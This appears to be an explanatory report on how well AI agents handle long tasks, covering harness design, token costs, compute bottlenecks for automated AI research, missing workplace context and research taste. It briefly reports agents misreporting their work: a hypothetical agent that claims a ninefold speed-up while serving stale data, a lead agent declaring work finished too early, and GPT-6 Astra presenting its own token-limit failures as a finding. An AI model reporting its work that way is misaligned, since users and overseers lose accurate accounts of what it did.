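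Dan and colleagues ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7%, and the harness for 0.3%. But the models solved 84% to 98% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement, and each attempt was limited to 50 minutes. Cost varied more between harnesses, with one model using twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. Vats and Golev found differences of up to 40-fold, while success rates differed by no more than eight percentage points.

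Cuadron and Gupta's study is more relevant to long jobs. On 58 of their sequences, they kept the model fixed and replaced the main experiment's simple harness with three fuller ones, including OpenAI's Codex. None of the four models did better in any of the new harnesses, and the results ranged from no change to a loss of 29 percentage points. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' view that the harness often determines how long a task an agent can finish. However, each request still began in a new session, so better memory had little chance to help, and none of the harnesses contained the hidden tests.

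A harness can make a large difference when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), the window was only 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and reacting when the agent repeated itself raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. Few current agents have to work with so little context. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, notes that long interactive sessions need memory management that short benchmark runs don't.

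These results suggest that a harness helps most when it gives the model information it would otherwise lack, such as the name of a failing test. Rearranging information the model already has helps much less, unless the context window is nearly full.

Better models have made several parts of the harness unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's harness regularly restarted it with an empty context window. Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the restarts were no longer needed. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into single features, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. The evaluator now checked the program only after the generator had finished building it, and was worth its cost only on tasks at the edge of what the model could do. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the generator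 built programs with fewer features.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects figures that support the same conclusion. On a standard set of programming tasks, the older GPT-4o solved between 23% and 39% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73% and 78%. The scores come from different sources, so the comparison is rough.

Removing a component can bring old problems back. Cursor dropped a judge agent that decided whether the work was finished, because the other agents seemed reliable enough. The lead agent, which had taken on many jobs at once, then began declaring the work finished too early, and Lin had to divide its duties again.

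Even a better model will need a safe place to run code and a way to recover when its computer crashes. Outside checks also remain useful. Opus 5.5, the best model in Cuadron and Gupta's study, still gained seven percentage points from being told that verification had failed. But newer models need that message less. Without any feedback, Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, finished 39% of the sequences, while Opus 5.5, released in September, finished 67%. That improvement is larger than any model got from the outside check.

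## The cost of long runs and the compute for experiments

Retries, separate evaluators and fresh starts can make agents more reliable, but they all use more computing power. Longer runs do too, because the model rereads its record at every step. For most tasks that agents can finish, the computing still costs little compared with a person's wages. In AI research, chips for experiments may be the scarcer resource, and an agent has to wait for them however fast it works.

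### Why cost can grow faster than length

Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token request. Each step adds another 2,000 tokens to the record: 500 that the model writes and 1,500 that its tools return. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the hundredth. If each step adds a tokens, the total the model reads over n steps is

a × n × (n + 1) / 2

If an agent adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step and rereads the whole record each time, it reads 10.1 million tokens over 100 steps, about 50 times the length of the final record. Over 200 steps it reads 40.2 million, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the reading.

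AI companies charge separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Anthropic's list price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, was $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. At those prices, the 100-step run costs $30.30 for reading and $0.75 for writing. Reading costs more in total because the model reads about 200 times as many tokens as it writes, even though each written token costs five times as much. Prices differ widely between models.

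Nearly all of this reading is repetition. With caching, the provider stores the results of its calculations on the earlier text, so the model fully processes only the new part. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text, the run costs $0.60 for new text, $2.97 for cached text and $0.75 for writing, or $4.32 in total. Caching works only while the beginning of the record stays the same, so if the harness edits an early message, the model has to process everything after it again.

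Caching lowers the price of each reread token but doesn't reduce the number of tokens reread, so the cost of a long run still grows almost with the square of its length. With compaction, the cost grows in proportion to the length. For example, if the harness replaces the record with a 2,000-token summary after every 100 steps, each block of 100 steps costs about the same as the first. The table leaves out the cost of the summaries, which is a few cents each.

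| Steps | No caching | Caching | Caching, and compaction every 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $31 | $4 | $4 |
| 200 | $122 | $15 | $9 |
| 400 | $484 | $53 | $17 |
| 800 | exceeds a million-token window | exceeds a million-token window | $35 |

Compacting every 50 steps would lower the cost per 100 steps from $4.32 to $2.82, but it would also double the number of times the agent could lose an instruction. Giving subtasks to agents with empty records saves money for the same reason compaction does.

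Real projects can cost about this much per session. Carlini's C compiler, for example, cost just under $20,000 over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about $10 each. With caching and compaction, a run doesn't suddenly become unaffordable at any particular length. A 10,000-step run at the prices above would cost about $430. That is cheap if the run replaces a month of skilled work, but the money is wasted if the agent got stuck at step 200.

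### When more spending stops helping

Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) whether agents were finishing longer tasks only because people were spending more on them. He used a METR chart that plots each model's 50% horizon against its budget per task. Every model's horizon rose with the budget at first and then levelled off, whereas a person paid for twice as many hours can do a task roughly twice as long.

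Ord divided a model's cost for a task at a given horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. He called the budget with the lowest hourly cost the model's sweet spot. He placed the model's saturation point where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limit of what they could do. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its time horizon of an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, which would make agents impractically expensive at first on the longest tasks they could do. He also warned that METR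 had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older one, o1, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

A larger problem is that Ord's method overstates the hourly cost. A model's horizon comes from a curve fitted to its results on all tasks, including those much longer than the horizon. When its budget rises above $10 per task, GPT-5 starts finishing some tasks that take people four to 16 hours, and these successes help raise its 50% horizon from about two hours to about three and a half. Ord's method divides the budget needed for those very long tasks by the much shorter horizon.

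Looking at individual runs in METR's data avoids this. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implies it would need a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. For recent leading models, successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. The horizon's doubling time also stays at about three months when counting only successful runs that cost less than 1/32 of what a person would be paid. Heavy spending therefore doesn't explain the growth in METR's horizons.

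The 3% figure is probably too low for work in general, because it leaves out failed runs and agents tend to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failures raises the cost noticeably for OpenAI's early reasoning models, like o1 and o3, but changes little for most others. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, an attempt would cost less than a third as much as paying a person.

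Failures matter more on tasks well beyond an agent's horizon. Suppose that attempts are independent and that something reliably shows which one succeeded. An agent that succeeds with probability p then needs 1/p attempts on average. In Ord's half-life model, the number of attempts for a task of length t is

2^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. That means two attempts at the horizon, 16 at four times the horizon and about 1,000 at ten times. If each attempt costs 3% of a person's pay, 16 attempts cost about half as much as the person, and 1,000 cost 30 times as much. Hamilton's curve, in which the hazard rate falls over time, gives about five attempts at four times the horizon and 16 at ten times. The price of a task far beyond the horizon therefore depends mostly on which curve is right.

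Both calculations are too optimistic, because agents fail some tasks on every attempt. A person may also have to check each attempt, and their time can easily cost more than the agent's.

Spending has bought much less in open-ended research. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contributors had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It based the hours on interviews with two of the most active contributors and a separate estimate by Claude Opus 4.6.

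METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for a gain of about 4%, but the models made only small contributions. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain. The agents were also at a disadvantage because they started from code that people had already improved many times, so the easiest gains were probably gone. Still, low-cost steps are not enough for this kind of work. The contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and an agent that is worse at picking ideas will spend more money on failures.

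### What OpenAI's researchers spend

People with easy access to agents can use a lot of computing, as OpenAI's researchers do. By October 2026, the median researcher there was using $2,400 of agent computing a day, about four times as much as in mid-August, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, each would use about $550,000 over 230 working days. The heaviest users, at the $23,000 a day Udinmwen reported, would use more than $5 million.

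These amounts are based on the list prices that outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. A company that pays list prices would have to justify the full amount.

Most of the spending seems to go toward running many agents at once. In October, agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. At the prices in the table above, $2,400 would pay for about 140 runs of 400 steps. Newer models may cost more per token, but the high bills are still not evidence that a single long run is too expensive.

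OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the leading agents. The median answer was 40% of the headcount. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers consider the agents worth a great deal of money, although the survey measured how useful people think agents are, not how much the agents achieve.

### Work that has to wait for experiments

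Some work takes the same time however much an organisation spends on agents. If a training run takes three days, it takes three days whether a person or an agent started it. Cells in a laboratory don't grow faster because an agent wrote the experimental plan in five minutes. If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting, and agents do everything else s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

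1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a ten-day project includes five days of waiting. If agents do the other five days of work ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days, which is 1.8 times faster. Even if they do that work instantly, the project still takes five days, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of two unless somebody shortens the wait.

The harness can pause an agent while an experiment runs and restart it when the results arrive, so waiting doesn't have to end an unattended run. A paused agent uses no tokens, but waiting adds to the elapsed time and reduces the number of ideas the agent can test before a deadline.

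An agent can shorten the wait by running experiments side by side, by trying an idea on a small model first, or by stopping a run that is clearly failing. Running experiments side by side takes more chips, and if none are free, ten experiments that an agent designs in an hour will have to wait. Small trials need fewer chips but can mislead, because some methods help only in large models.

It is hard to measure how much agents help researchers run more experiments. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex and reached a record in August 2026. But the company's computing power had also grown considerably since 2025, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without Codex.

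A security measure provided a cleaner test of how scarce chips were. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the compute allotted to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, but this doesn't show how valuable those experiments were, since people also use idle chips for low-value work.

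### Whether compute will hold back automated research

If AI research depends mainly on experiments, agents that do the thinking and coding faster should speed it up very little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence against the strong versions of this view that economists have proposed.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true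 factor were 1.3 or 3.

AP (2026) reported the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, which is broader than what METR measured. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to research with unclear goals.

The estimate also depends on which models METR included and how it fitted the trend:

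- With Anthropic's models only, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9.
- With models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It didn't run a controlled experiment, and readers can't check most of its reasons because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

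Evidence important to the argument about compute is missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends partly on models that outsiders can't test.

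If METR is right, agents must be saving researchers far more than half their time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in two stages. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training methods use that power. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the pace of research R depends on labour L and compute C as

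R = √(L × C)

With the same compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

On the strong bottleneck view, R is the smaller of L and C, so extra labour achieves nothing while compute stays the same. Many intermediate views are possible. In one simple version, labour and compute can partly replace each other, but with fixed compute, research can never go more than four times as fast:

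R = ((L^−½ + C^−½) / 2)^−2

Here is how fast research would go on each view if compute stayed the same and labour increased:

| View | 4 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's assumption | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| Later bottleneck | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Strong bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is essentially how Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets METR's result. Labour has started growing faster and compute hasn't, yet progress has roughly doubled in speed. He concludes that this rules out the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. But he thinks a later bottleneck was always more plausible, and a twofold speed-up can't rule that out. The first two rows of the table barely differ at four times the labour, and METR's uncertainty is much larger than that difference.

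The staff's own figure doesn't settle the matter either. With 12 times the labour, Cotra's formula gives a pace of about 3.5 and the later-bottleneck formula about 2.4, while she estimates the actual pace at two to three. She attributes the shortfall to ideas getting harder to find, but a mild shortage of compute would have the same effect. People are also poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

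Sceptics also argue that the recent speed-up may owe less to agents than METR thinks. Davidson himself attributes some of it to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which would have helped human researchers too. If agents contributed little, the doubling is weak evidence on whether labour can make up for a lack of compute, and the strong bottleneck view could still be right. METR's guess of 80% makes that unlikely, but most of the evidence behind the guess is hidden.

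The other argument is that many improvements may work only at large scale. If so, researchers could not find them by running thousands of small experiments, and methods would improve more slowly whenever the largest training runs stopped growing. Davidson takes this possibility seriously, though he counts METR's failure to find a coming bottleneck as evidence against it. Agents would still help prepare the large runs, but the number of those runs would limit how fast methods improved.

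If a company's researchers become ten times faster, it will change how it uses its chips. It can give more of them to the people and agents whose experiments are most informative, and choose projects that need less compute. These changes ease any compute bottleneck but don't remove it. They also make bad choices more harmful, because an agent that fills the queue with poor experiments delays the good ones.

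Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if each improvement didn't speed up the next, so the dispute is mostly about what happens after that. If compute is the limit, faster agents will soon add little to the pace of research, and companies will have to buy more chips to go faster. If compute isn't the limit, the pace will keep rising as labour grows from ten times its old level to a hundred, where the first two formulas in the table differ by a factor of three.

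## Missing context and unstated requirements in real work

More computing power doesn't help an agent that lacks information about what its user wants. People at work rely on past conversations, in-house conventions and unwritten standards, while a benchmark task comes with everything the agent needs. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google and the research group Epoch AI published results from their own employees' work, where agents needed help far more often than you would expect from their benchmark scores. Missing context probably explains only part of the difference.

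### What a colleague knows and an agent doesn't

METR makes its time-horizon tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both the agents and the people it times. It notes that most real work also draws on tacit knowledge, which is what people know but haven't put into words.

Suppose the sales manager of an online shop writes to a programmer, "Can you make the dashboard faster?" On a benchmark, the same request might read, "The page in this folder takes nine seconds to load. Bring it under two seconds without changing any of the numbers on it." A programmer who has worked at the shop for three years doesn't need the longer version, and she also knows several things that it leaves out:

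| What the programmer knows | Where the information is |
| --- | --- |
| The shop has four dashboards, and the manager means the one for today's orders | The manager's earlier messages |
| The page is only a problem first thing in the morning | A conversation in the corridor |
| Staff phone customers about orders placed minutes ago, so the figures must be current | Nowhere, because everyone on the team knows it |
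| A new database will replace the slow one next month | Another team's plans |
| Reviewers turn down changes that take more than ten minutes to read | Nowhere |

An agent that gets only the manager's sentence might proceed like this:

1. It searches the code, finds four dashboards and happens to choose the right one.
2. It loads the page and measures nine seconds, eight of which go on one search of the orders database.
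3. It changes the program to save the result of that search and repeat it only once an hour. The page now loads in one second.
4. It makes the same change to six similar pages, runs the tests, which pass, and reports that the dashboard is nine times faster.

The dashboard's order data can now be up to an hour old, so staff phone customers about orders that have already changed. The tests didn't catch the problem because they use a fixed set of orders, which never goes out of date. A reviewer would have rejected the work anyway for changing seven pages at once. The programmer might have loaded the newest orders first, or told the manager to wait a month for the new database.

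The more unstated requirements a task has, the less likely an agent is to meet them all, just as it is less likely to complete a longer chain of steps. If the agent's usual way of working happens to satisfy each requirement 90% of the time, independently, it satisfies all of them 59% of the time when there are five and 35% of the time when there are ten. Retrying helps with random errors but does little for unstated requirements, because every attempt starts from the same incomplete information.

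### Work that passes the tests but not the review

In August 2025, METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the tests written by the projects' own developers 38% of the time, but people at METR reviewed the code and judged none of it ready to add to the project as it stood. The usual problems were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain.

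For a larger comparison published in March 2026, METR asked the maintainers of several open-source projects, who decide what goes into the code, to review agents' solutions that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. Some of the rejected solutions may have needed only one round of feedback, which is how newcomers usually learn a project's conventions.

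A freelancer also starts with no history at the client's company, so freelance work shows how agents perform when the human has little local knowledge either. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Human Progress, people compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The rate has since risen rapidly, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of the models tested when Human Progress published its account.

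The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one failure on the center's benchmark. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom design that it had made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show had no surface textures and the wrong shapes. A program that checked only whether both files existed would have passed this work. The center also built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that it still needed human judges.

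Epoch AI tested whether agents could do its own employees' jobs. The October round gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the standards it sets for its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65% automated. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

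The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked it for a chart. The model crammed in so much that the chart was hard to read, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

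Neither mistake came from a lack of information. Fable 5.1 had the examples, and a careful researcher from any organisation would have suspected the token limit. So missing context explains only part of the gap Epoch found between agents and employees.

In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, even though the two named in the title lead its index of AI capabilities. The tasks come from a single organisation, so other employers might get different results. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered, which keeps the average score low even as agents take over more of the work. For example, it removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly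 automates that step.

### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on agents in daily use. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent go through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. For OpenAI's November report, it updated the method and estimated how often agents completed tasks without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

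| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents finished some of the remaining tasks with help. Earlier in the year, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, agents finished at least 70% of tasks of that length, with or without help. The figure may be lower, because the two reports used different methods and agents probably needed less help by October.

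Results also varied with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents completed 79% of jobs without intervention when the work involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when it involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Many of the remaining 75% may have succeeded with help, although Udinmwen's article describes them as failures.

One likely reason for the difference is that a training run produces numbers that show when something is wrong. Code for serving models has to fit into a large system that other teams also change, and it may have to meet unstated limits on speed and memory. The two kinds of job may also differ in length, so we can't tell from the comparison how much context matters.

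OpenAI cautions that the tasks researchers give to agents may have changed between March and October. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well and assigned more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. If they came to trust agents more and gave them harder or vaguer tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, finds that AI has not significantly sped up the company's AI research from end to end. Agents are automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved.

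### Why benchmark figures are so much higher

Naam argues that these internal figures show how badly benchmarks, with their tidy tasks, mislead forecasters. He finds that, for the same models, 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as either company's internal horizon.

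Naam also compares the internal figures with the best models available on 1 September, whose 80% horizon he estimates at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and nine minutes respectively. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict.

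OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve through the two bands for each month, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. Two data points per month are very few, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range those points cover. But the pattern makes sense if agents are getting better at long tasks while a fairly constant share of tasks needs a person, regardless of length.

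#### How Naam got the benchmark figure

One objection to Naam's argument is that he inferred the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may not be the right measure. METR considered its older tasks unreliable above 16 hours, so it couldn't use them to confirm a horizon of 26.7 hours. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times could also shift any horizon by a factor of up to 2.3.

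Such errors are too small to remove a 33-fold gap, and the estimate for OpenAI's models looks plausible. If the internal horizon is 12 minutes at 80% success, a 33-fold gap implies a benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours. For most leading models, METR's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the 50% horizon would be 26 hours or more. This is consistent with the working week that Faisal reported for GPT-6 Astra and other recent models. At 50% success, the gap between benchmark tasks and office work would then be roughly 12- to 18-fold, about half as large as at 80%.

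If real tasks resemble METR's, the ratio also exaggerates the difference in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI models. The internal horizon of 12 minutes falls within that range, where a small change in the success rate could change the horizon a lot, so the ratio of 33 could easily have been 15 or 60.

#### Tasks that nobody could finish

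An agent can't complete some requests, however capable it is. The fault may be in another company's software, or the agent may not have permission to open the files it needs. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, but an employee can still ask an agent for something impossible.

Even a small share of impossible tasks greatly shortens the 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope of GPT-5's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than four-fifths, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. If 20% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete every possible task to reach 80%, and with any larger share it has no 80% horizon.

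#### Whose working time counts

METR bases its human completion times on people who are new to the project, and an insider can be much faster. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's time-horizon paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code.

OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimates the time for a researcher who knows the company's code, a task that METR would count as five hours might count as one hour or less. A factor of five would reduce Naam's gap from 33-fold to six- to sevenfold, and if 15% of tasks were impossible, that would account for most of the remaining gap.

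So the benchmark and the internal data can both be roughly right, although nobody has published the share of impossible tasks or shown whose time OpenAI's classifier estimates. If both are right, that would weaken Naam's case that the benchmarks are wrong, but it would not help a manager who wants to know how often staff will have to step in. If an agent performs like a contractor on the first day, a company gets less from it than from an employee with the same skills who knows the work.

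#### Differences between companies

The public models don't support another objection, that Anthropic may be so far ahead that figures from OpenAI and Google don't reflect the best agents. According to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic could still have stronger unreleased models or use its agents better, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is hard to reconcile with Google's finding. But Naam points out that Anthropic hasn't published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't make the same comparison.

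### What would close the gap

#### Access to records

With access to the manager's messages, the shop's agent could have found out which dashboard she meant, and another team's plans would have revealed the new database. OpenAI's experience suggests that agents can use such local information well. Its staff say that coding agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

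This is indirect evidence, since OpenAI doesn't say how many of the agents' answers were right. Troubleshooting also suits agents because the system gives an error message and it's clear whether a fix worked. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart shows that relevant examples aren't always enough when the standard is a matter of style.

#### Written instructions

Agents can't find unwritten rules in a team's records, so some teams write those rules down for them. Codex users can save instructions for a complicated workflow as a "skill" and share it with others. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of users used skills. A skill for the shop's dashboards could state that order figures must never be more than a minute old, and every later agent would then have that rule.

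People can only write down the rules they are aware of, and they often notice a rule only when somebody breaks it. Writing the rules down may also become harder as agents improve. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks the newest models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors, which makes their weaknesses harder to describe. Users who can't say what is wrong with a piece of work can't write an instruction to fix it.

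#### Clarifying questions

An agent can also ask. Let p be the chance that its guess about a requirement is wrong, r the time a person would spend repairing the result, and q the time it takes a person to answer. Asking saves human time if

p × r > q

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that hourly figures would be unacceptable, that repairing the mistake would take two hours, and that the manager could answer in two minutes. Guessing would take up an average of 24 minutes of somebody's time, so the agent should ask. If the chance is only 1%, the average falls to just over a minute, and the agent should carry on. The repair usually takes longer if the agent has built more on the wrong guess, so it should ask early. A few questions at the start could also let it work for hours without interruption.

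Agents already do some of this, as when Claude Code stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. But the rule works only if the agent notices that it is guessing, and nothing in the shop's code or the manager's message suggested that the age of the figures mattered. GPT-6 Astra's token limit is a similar case, because the model didn't treat its own setting as a possible mistake.

Counting interventions can also make a sensible question look like a failure. If an agent asks which dashboard the manager means and then does the job perfectly, the question still counts as an intervention. A company that rewards low intervention counts may therefore end up with agents that guess instead of asking.

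#### Longer service with one team

New employees learn most unwritten rules by breaking them and being corrected. An agent gets corrections too, but it starts the next session without them unless the harness has saved them. Many corrections are easy to save because they are already text. If a reviewer comments that a change is too large to read, the harness could add that comment to the instructions for every later session. Programmers would then have to explain each rule only once.

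It is less clear whether an agent that works with one team for months would eventually need as little explanation as a colleague. OpenAI's figures rose between March and October, but in that time the models improved, researchers got more practice at delegating, and the company may have recorded more of its knowledge in a form agents can use. To separate these effects, a company could give the same model the same tasks twice, once with a year of one team's notes and once without.

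Some of what a colleague learns never reaches a computer. Mollick notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one of many tasks. The shop's programmer learned about the slow mornings from a corridor conversation, and an agent would know about them only if she or the manager wrote that down.

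## Judgement about what is worth doing

An agent with access to all of a team's records would still have to decide what to work on. It might make a shop's dashboard load in one second when the real problem is that customers have stopped buying. The skill of choosing which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing is called research taste. The term comes from science, but any long job whose goal leaves room for choice needs the same skill. Several groups tested agents' taste in 2026 and found it much weaker than their ability to carry out a plan, though AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics that same year.

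### Four kinds of decision

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why fewer visitors are completing their purchases. The decline began in March, when the shop introduced a delivery charge. The agent has at least four kinds of decision to make:

| Decision | Poor choice | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a question | Which colour of "buy" button works best? | Does the delivery charge put people off? |
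| Choosing a measure of success | Clicks on the button | Orders that customers pay for and keep |
| Reading an ambiguous result | Crediting a new page for a 3% rise during a holiday sale | Comparing it with visitors who saw the old page in the same week |
| Dropping a dead end | Trying a fifth page design after four made no difference | Going back to the delivery charge |

The dates of the charge and the sale are in records the agent can read, so none of the poor choices comes from missing information.

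Researchers can test each kind of decision separately. They can have experts rate the agent's questions, check whether its measure matches what the user wants, and compare its interpretation of a result with what a repeat experiment finds. They can also use the agent's logs to see how long it kept pursuing an idea after the evidence was against it.

### What a wrong direction costs

Coding errors often make a test fail, but usually nothing warns an agent that it is working on the wrong thing. An agent producing new page designs, for example, can do days of correct work that nobody needs, because each page loads properly and passes its tests. The amount of wasted work depends on how soon somebody checks what the agent is doing.

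Suppose an agent takes wrong turns at a constant rate of λ per hour, never notices them, and does nothing useful after the first one until a person reviews its work. If a person reviews the work every T hours, the average number of hours wasted between reviews is

T − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

For an agent that takes a wrong turn once every 40 hours on average, the formula gives these losses:

| Hours between reviews | Hours wasted | Share of the time wasted |
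| --- | --- | --- |
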